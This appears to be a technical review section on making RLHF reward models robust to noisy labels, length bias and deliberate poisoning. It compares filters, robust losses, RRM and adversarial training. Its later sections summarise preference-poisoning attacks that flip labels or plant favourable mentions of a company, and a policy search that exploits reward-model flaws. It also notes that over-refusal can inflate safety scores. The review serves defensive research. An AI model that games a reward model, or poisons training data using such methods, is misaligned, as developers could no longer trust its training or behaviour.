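In language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models using R3M combined with DPO. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' responses with those of the instruction-tuned starting model on 800 prompts per task. On dialogue, R3M won 64.1% of the time, plain DPO 59.9%, and a filter that drops pairs with small learned margins 55.1%. On summarization, R3M won 62.1% of the time, plain DPO 57.7%, and the filter 62.6%. Compared with plain DPO, the filter improved the win rate on summarization but lowered it on dialogue, where R3M had treated far fewer labels as outliers.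 When few labels are wrong, a filter has less noise to remove and may discard useful pairs.

### Losses that widen or narrow margins

DPO's margins come from the policy's own probabilities, so a loss that changes the margins also directly changes how far the policy moves. Zhang, Jing and colleagues compared DPO policies trained with CRM's filter against those trained with each robust loss. The table gives CRM's lead, its win percentage minus its loss percentage, as judged by GPT-4. A small lead means the other method did nearly as well as CRM.

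| Opponent | Arena-Hard: no flips, 20%, 40% | MT-Bench: no flips, 20%, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 6, 17, 37 | 19, 21, 52 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 46, 50, 66 | 57, 62, 35 |
| Flip correction (rDPO) | 5, 9, 27 | 25, 4, 29 |
| ROPO | 6, 23, 38 | 22, 21, 35 |

Among the losses, flip correction came closest to CRM in all four tests with added flips. Label smoothing fell furthest behind in five of the six tests, including the two without added flips. This ranking is the opposite of what the overconfidence argument implies, because flip correction widens margins and label smoothing narrows them.

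Part of the gap may come from the amount of training rather than from robustness, since smoothing weakens each update and flip correction strengthens it. A developer could offset some of this by changing β or training longer. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, too few for differences of a few points to be meaningful. Even so, narrow margins didn't protect these policies and may have kept them from learning enough.

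### Best-of-n and PPO with 25% of labels flipped

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested their method with both best-of-n and PPO. Only PPO is affected by the scale of the reward scores, so the comparison helps separate the effects of ranking from those of scale.

Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the language model's original output layer next to the new layer that produces the reward. Both layers read the same internal features. The training loss is

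(1 − α)·(logistic loss on the comparison) + α·(text-generation loss)

In the default version, the second term, a text-generation loss, raises the probability of the preferred response. The reasoning is that the reward layer starts with random weights, and training through it can distort features the language model learned in pretraining. The text-generation term helps preserve those features and leaves the network less room to overfit. GRM does not assume a flip rate, and it uses the ordinary comparison loss.

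Yang and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label 20,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on those comparisons. The policy had 2 billion parameters. For best-of-n, they drew up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 test prompts, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 5. The competing methods included label smoothing, added margins and an ensemble of three reward models.

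Overoptimization appeared even with no flipped labels. Under best-of-n with the 7-billion-parameter proxies, gold reward rose by about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the plain reward model. With some of the other methods, gold reward leveled off or fell once KL divergence passed 4 (n of about 150). Overoptimization was stronger under PPO, where gold reward kept rising with GRM but began to fall early in training with the other methods.

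The researchers then reversed 25% of the labels. Most of the reward models showed more severe overoptimization than before, under both best-of-n and PPO. With GRM, gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and didn't drop much afterward.

Since all the methods used the same n, GRM's lead in best-of-n must come from better ranking among the responses that scored highest. Better ranking probably explains much of its lead in PPO too, although those policies weren't matched on KL divergence, and differences in scale may also have contributed.

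### Ensembles and KL penalties

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. In the tests without flips, Yang and colleagues found that ensembles made optimization more robust, especially with the lowest score, but less so than GRM did. The ensemble also requires training three models instead of one.

Flipped labels limit how much an ensemble can help, because all its members learn from the same wrong labels. In the earlier model of independent normal errors, a reward model with an error variance of 1 gives a gold gain of 1.77 at n = 100. Averaging three models with unrelated errors cuts the variance to 0.33 and raises the gain to 2.17. If half of each model's error variance comes from flips that all three share, averaging cuts the variance only to 0.67 and raises the gain only to 1.94. Taking the lowest of the three scores has the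 same weakness, because it lowers a score only where the models disagree.

This fits CRM's accuracy results, where two reward models that exchanged data during training were each much more accurate than two independent models combined afterward. An ensemble can only average out what its members have learned, including from wrong labels that a filter could have removed beforehand.

A KL penalty doesn't compensate for a bad reward model. Yang and colleagues describe a PPO objective that includes one, yet most of their policies still overoptimized. With the denoised reward models of Wang and colleagues, PPO remained stable without the penalty. The setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but cleaner labels seem to provide some of the stability that developers otherwise get from the penalty.

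### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Shang and colleagues' work on training dynamics found only weak correlations between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement of a policy trained on it. Pan and colleagues found a much more consistent pattern in their 2026 CleanRM paper, which compared methods for handling noisy labels. They trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF labels for single responses rather than pairs, with simulated noise whose rate varied from response to response. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3.1-8B as policies and measured their safety on the HarmBench, FFT and DAN benchmarks.

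The table shows the average of the three safety scores, where higher is safer, next to the errors on clean test labels. FasTEN, NDX and TrainRef are earlier methods for learning from noisy labels. FasTEN, TrainRef and CleanRM also use a small set of trusted labels, equal in size to 5% of the training data.

| Method | Squared error | Absolute error | Safety, Qwen | Safety, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
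| Plain training | 0.086 | 0.231 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| FasTEN | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| NDX | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.057 | 0.112 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| TrainRef | 0.057 | 0.085 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| CleanRM | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Ranking the methods by squared error gives the same order as ranking them by safety, on every benchmark and for both policies, though separating SelectiveRM from TrainRef by squared error takes more decimal places. SelectiveRM, the optimal transport filter, used no trusted labels and still did better than FasTEN, so having such labels matters less than how a method uses them.

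Absolute error predicts the policies less well than squared error does. TrainRef has lower absolute error than CleanRM, and FasTEN has lower absolute error than NDX, but the policies ranked in the opposite order in both cases. When labels are 0 or 1, a model minimizes its expected squared error by predicting the true probability, but it minimizes its expected absolute error by predicting the more likely label. Squared error therefore rewards calibration as well as ranking, while absolute error rewards overconfidence. TrainRef had the smaller total absolute error but must have made more large mistakes than CleanRM, and its policies were less safe. This is the closest these experiments come to evidence that a reward model's calibration matters to the policy, but it rests on two pairs of methods that differ in many other ways.

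The safety scores are also a limited measure of policy quality. A policy that refused too many harmless requests could still score well. Pan and colleagues report the scores without KL divergences, so the safer policies may score higher simply because they moved further from the initial policy.

Results for BNRM, which builds the reward from a sparse set of non-negative factors, are less orderly. Duan and colleagues used it to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a curated dataset, which raised accuracy on RewardBench from 93.1% to 93.6%. They then trained two policies of the same size with PPO and gave them eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, while that of OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT hardly changed, going from 62.1% to 62.3%. (These averages come from the individual scores. The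 paper prints lower averages for the starting policies, which make the gains look like 12.2 and 6.6 points.)

Four of the five other reward models did better than BNRM on the second policy. For the first policy, two question-answering tests account for 94% of the total gain, including a 39-point jump on TriviaQA. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so a change in how it formats its answers may explain much of the jump.

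Duan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare the trained Llama policy with the original on Arena-Hard, where the trained policy won 50% of the time and lost 22%. Of two human experts who judged 50 pairs, one preferred the trained policy by 52% to 42% and the other by 50% to 20%. PPO with BNRM therefore seems to have improved the policy, but this test did not include a policy trained with a plain reward model. The reward model in these PPO runs also had no added label noise. BNRM was tested with flipped labels only for accuracy, so its effect on policies under noise is still unknown.

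The choice of test set can change which reward model looks best. Duan and colleagues tested several methods by training 2-billion-parameter reward models on 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback with 25% of the labels flipped. Label smoothing scored slightly higher than GRM on RewardBench (65.8% to 65.0%), but GRM scored higher on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs (71.1% to 65.7%). GRM had also done well in Yang and colleagues' policy experiments, which used prompts from Unified-Feedback, and the held-out scores fit those results much better than the RewardBench scores do. Accuracy seems to be a better guide to policy performance when the test prompts resemble those the policy will train on.

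Noisy test labels can reverse the ranking of reward models. In 2024 experiments by Wang and colleagues, the plain and margin-only models scored higher on the original validation labels than the denoised models that kept PPO stable. A developer who relied on those labels would have chosen a reward model that had learned the labelers' mistakes.

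## Consistent errors that robust training can leave in place

Small-loss selection, R3M and the symmetric losses all reduce the influence of labels that contradict the reward model. That works for random flips, but the model can easily fit a mistake that labelers keep making, and the labels that contradict the model may then be the correct ones.

### A filter that removes the evidence against length

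Suppose labelers compare a longer and a shorter answer in each of 100 pairs, and the longer answer is better in 50 of them. The labelers choose correctly in those 50 pairs, but they also pick the longer answer in 20 of the 50 pairs where the shorter one is better. They therefore pick the longer answer 70 times and the shorter one 30 times, and 20% of the labels are wrong.

Early in training, a reward model may have learned little beyond a preference for longer answers. It gives the longer answer a margin of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so labels favoring the longer answer have a loss of 0.36 and labels favoring the shorter one have a loss of 1.20. A filter that drops the 20 labels with the highest loss removes only correct labels, 20 of the 30 that favor the shorter answer. The share of wrong labels rises from 20% to 25%, and the margin for the longer answer grows to 1.95.

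The table gives this model's margin under several treatments. The right margin is 0, because length says nothing about quality here.

| Treatment | Labels for longer and shorter | Margin for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 and 30 | 0.85 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 70 and 30 | 0.66 |
| Flip correction, ε = 0.2 | 70 and 30 | 1.61 |
| R3M, λ = 0.1 | 70 and 30 | 3.11 |
| Drop the 20 labels with the highest loss | 70 and 10 | 1.95 |
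| Reverse the 20 labels with the highest loss | 90 and 10 | 2.20 |
| Drop exactly the wrong labels | 50 and 30 | 0.51 |
| Reverse exactly the wrong labels | 50 and 50 | 0 |

Flip correction nearly doubles the bias even with the correct error rate, because its formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Even a perfect filter leaves some bias, because the shorter answer was better in every pair it drops.

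If the developer also filters the held-out pairs in the same way, the model trained on filtered pairs rises from 70% to 87.5% accuracy on the recorded labels, but it still picks the better answer only half the time.

A policy then exploits the wider margin. With β = 0.5, a policy that starts out writing long and short answers equally often ends up writing long ones 84% of the time with the unfiltered reward model and 98% with the filtered one. Raising β would fix this if the reward model scored only length. But suppose the model also learns to give better answers 1 extra point. A better, shorter answer then outscores a worse, longer one under the unfiltered model, where length is worth 0.85 points, but not under the filtered one, where it is worth 1.95. Because the filter changes which answer ranks higher, it harms best-of-n as well as PPO.

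The example depends on the model learning length before quality. A model that already recognizes the better answer fits the two kinds of pairs separately. Where the shorter answer is better, 30 of the 50 labels are correct, so the correct labels have a loss of 0.51 and the wrong ones 0.92. The filter therefore removes exactly the 20 wrong labels. This no longer works if labelers prefer the longer answer in more than half of those pairs.

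*A Long Way to Go* (2023) provides evidence that reward models learn length early and rely on it. It tracked the margin of each training pair over several epochs on three datasets. Most margins stayed near zero. When the model confidently agreed with the label, the label usually favored the longer answer. In the overwhelming majority of confident errors, the model scored the longer answer higher but the label favored the shorter one. A small-loss filter drops the pairs with these confident errors first.

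The paper didn't test such a filter, so the claim that filtering widens the length margin is an inference. It did test something close to the reverse, training on roughly the half of the data where the model was least confident. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack (technical questions) and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD. Accuracy also fell, by 3 to 11 points.

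The labels were only slightly biased toward longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match 56% of them on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. PPO still amplified this bias. On WebGPT, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores at a given length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

One earlier result is evidence against this problem. GPT-4 rated the policy trained using the low-loss half of HH-RLHF above the one trained using the full dataset. But AI judges can miss consistent errors. In *A Long Way to Go*, PPO with a reward for length alone beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, while PPO with the learned reward models won 58% and 63%.

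A more direct check is to split the test pairs by whether the winner is longer, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. The word-counting model above would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other. Developers who use a separate reward model to choose training data need the same check on that model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances its data by length and adds a length penalty before using its reward models to select comparisons.

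### RRM and features unrelated to the prompt

Label-noise methods try to identify wrong labels. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) instead keeps every label and tries to stop the reward model from learning the wrong reason for it.

Their causal account says a label can be influenced by a contextual signal and by artifacts. The contextual signal is how well each response answers the prompt. An artifact is any feature of the responses that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. A model can't always learn to separate the two from ordinary training data, because both responses in a pair are on topic. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by always choosing the longer response.

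RRM (robust reward model) breaks this link by adding pairs that include responses to other prompts. For each comparison, it takes the four responses from two random other comparisons. Pairing each of the two original responses with each of these four gives eight new pairs, and the on-topic response is labeled the winner in all of them. Pairing the four off-topic responses with each other gives six more pairs, which are labeled ties. Over the whole dataset, each response wins four of the new pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. A score that ignores the prompt therefore does best on these pairs by rating all responses equally.

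The paper also claims to prove that training on the augmented data removes the influence of artifacts, but this claim is too strong. A model could learn to prefer on-topic answers and, between two on-topic answers, the longer one. That rule fits every added pair and still helps predict the original comparisons. Experiments would be needed to show whether a network learns it.

Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 public comparisons, whose curators had already deleted pairs with similar scores as likely to be mislabeled. About 60% of the winners were still longer than the losers. The researchers trained a first reward model, ran it on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This is the opposite of small-loss selection, but it makes sense here because the way the new pairs are built determines their labels, so a high loss usually means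 that the model is wrong. The final training set had 2.4 million comparisons, with the lengths of winners and losers much closer to balanced.

RRM raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. On data with many flipped labels, CRM's filter instead improved reasoning and reduced accuracy on Chat Hard. The two methods were tested on different models and data, but the contrast fits the idea that filtering removes pairs that contradict surface features, while RRM adds more of them.

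The next table shows how policies perform on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares their responses with GPT-4's. For best-of-n, the reward models chose among responses from Gemma-2-9b-it. For DPO, they picked the best and worst of five responses to each training prompt.

| Policy | Reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Plain | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
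| Best of 8 | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Plain | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Plain | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

Going from 8 to 64 samples added 15 points to the length-controlled win rate with RRM and fewer than 4 with the plain reward model, so extra optimization helped far more with RRM. The DPO gain is mostly due to length, since the ordinary win rate rose by only 2 points. ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate scores for quality and length, did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench (8.39 vs. 8.31) but worse on AlpacaEval.

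Accuracy predicted these results poorly. A plain 2-billion-parameter reward model scored 71.0% on RewardBench, almost 10 points below the larger plain model, but its best-of-8 policy had a length-controlled win rate of 44.2%, compared with 36.9% for the larger model's policy. The smaller model also chose shorter responses. The larger model may have learned the length rule better.

Liu and colleagues also added an artifact, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 10% of the winning responses in the training data and then to a share of the responses that best-of-n chose from. Best-of-n chose responses with the phrase less often with RRM than with the plain reward model. This is the paper's clearest evidence, because the researchers knew that the phrase had nothing to do with quality.

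RRM assumes that everything worth rewarding depends on the prompt, but the researchers acknowledge that safety often doesn't. The method can record an unsafe but on-topic response as the winner, and it treats a safe and an unsafe response as tied if both are off topic. It also leaves wrong labels between on-topic responses in place, so it complements label-noise methods but doesn't replace them.

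The paper has no PPO results, but *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains policies with PPO against reward models that use a different causal method. It finds that stronger regularization makes the reward models rank shorter responses higher. Later work tries to be more selective about which features to discourage. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, generates answers that differ in specific attributes, some relevant to quality and some not. Correcting a bias can also produce the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues compared short and long correct answers to mathematics questions and found that an older reward model favored the long ones, while some leading models penalized them.

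### Poisoned comparisons

An attacker can create a consistent error on purpose. Poisoned comparisons all favor the same behavior, so a reward model can learn to reward that behavior even if the poisoned comparisons are a small share of the data.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tested small-loss filtering against such an attack and checked its effect on the policy after PPO. The attack flipped the labels on 5% of a safety dataset to make a 7-billion-parameter policy write longer answers. As a defense, the researchers dropped the 5% of pairs with the highest loss and retrained.

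| Reward model's training data | Test pairs where the longer response scores higher | Policy's average length in tokens | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.5% | 63.1 | 7.4% |
| Poisoned | 50.2% | 85.6 | 9.9% |
| Poisoned, then filtered | 49.5% | 76.8 | 12.0% |

The filter hardly changed how the reward model scored length. It removed about two fifths of the extra length from the policy's answers, but harmful responses became more common than with no filter. The filter probably discarded useful safety comparisons along with some of the poison, though these figures don't show how many poisoned pairs it caught. The reward model's accuracy on safety was 69.9% with clean data, 69.0% after poisoning and 69.9% after filtering, so a developer who checked only safety accuracy would have thought the filter had worked.

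*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) reports a similar failure with far fewer poisoned labels. In its language model experiment, attackers controlled 0.3% of the labels, and neither removing high-loss pairs nor the other defenses tested had a significant effect. A defense based on differential privacy, which limits how much can be inferred about any one label, did better on product recommendations. With 10% of labels poisoned, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks promoting an item and about 40% for attacks demoting one.

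Filtering examples by their content instead of their loss has also worked poorly. *DPOison-VL* (2026) finds that three such filters have trouble separating poisoned comparisons from clean ones in training data for models that handle images and text.

The effect of optimizing against a reward model with consistent errors is clearest for best-of-n. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied attacks meant to make a language model mention a chosen company or group favorably or unfavorably. Poisoned examples made up 1 to 5% of the data. Accuracy on clean comparisons stayed at about 72% on both datasets, but the poisoned reward models preferred responses with the attacker's message over good ordinary responses 80 to 95% of the time.

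The researchers then ran three rounds of training in which the policy wrote 32 responses to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. The message spread in 18 of 24 cases. In the worst cases, it appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked responses, including answers to unrelated prompts. The policy's supervised training data was also poisoned, so the reward model wasn't the only cause. But a clean reward model ranking the same responses seldom ranked one containing the message first until most of them contained it. This suggests that getting reward model data from a trusted source is a useful defense. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect PPO to amplify the message as well, but they didn't test this. The PPO evidence comes from the length attack in *RLHFPoison*.

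The size of the threat is still uncertain. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them to mislead training. It also notes that robust methods typically assume random corruption, not an attacker who chooses which comparisons to corrupt. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies the same limitation for training on fixed datasets and proposes versions of DPO to address it. *PoisonBench* tested 22 models and found that larger ones weren't always more resistant to poisoning.

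Collecting labels differently may help more than using another loss function. One safety dataset has about 330,000 question-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, so four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* recommends using many annotators and taking the majority vote on each pair. That would outvote a few attackers, but it would not correct a preference for longer answers that most annotators share.

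### Searching for errors with a policy

RRM adds responses at random, and most of them are easy to reject. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to find responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. The adversarial policy learns to maximize

R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is the other one and λ is usually above 1. The response must also score higher under R₁ than the starting model's average response does. A response that meets both conditions looks good to one reward model and bad to the other.

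The researchers keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one with an above-average response from the starting model and label the latter as the winner. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer finds successful attacks.

Disagreement between the models predicts low gold reward only when it is large. Its correlation with gold reward was almost zero (−0.05) on ordinary responses but −0.70 on the adversarial responses. Penalizing all disagreement during policy training would therefore mostly add noise.

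The search found serious flaws in public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100% of sampled cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to text without punctuation. These flaws mostly didn't carry over from one reward model to another.

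In tests with a gold reward model, adversarial training raised the policy's best gold reward only slightly. Its main benefit was that the reward declined less afterward. With human preference data and AI judges, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. RRM was a strong competitor but less stable. RewardBench accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a standard benchmark would not have shown most of the improvement. Adversarial training took 672 GPU-hours in total, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

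Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. Wrong labels could also contribute. If the human judgments of the Nemotron attacks are typical, the response labeled as better isn't clearly better in about a fifth of such pairs.

Small-loss filtering could undo the benefit of Adv-RM's adversarial pairs. The reward model under attack prefers the response that Adv-RM records as the loser, so these pairs start with a high loss and the filter would tend to drop them. Nobody has tested the two methods together, but a developer who wants both should probably filter the human labels first and leave the adversarial pairs unfiltered.

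Adv-RM also can't find an error that both reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Two models trained on the 100 comparisons in the length example, in different random orders, would both favor longer answers, so the search would find no disagreement between them. To catch the error, Adv-RM would need a second reward model trained on labels without that bias.
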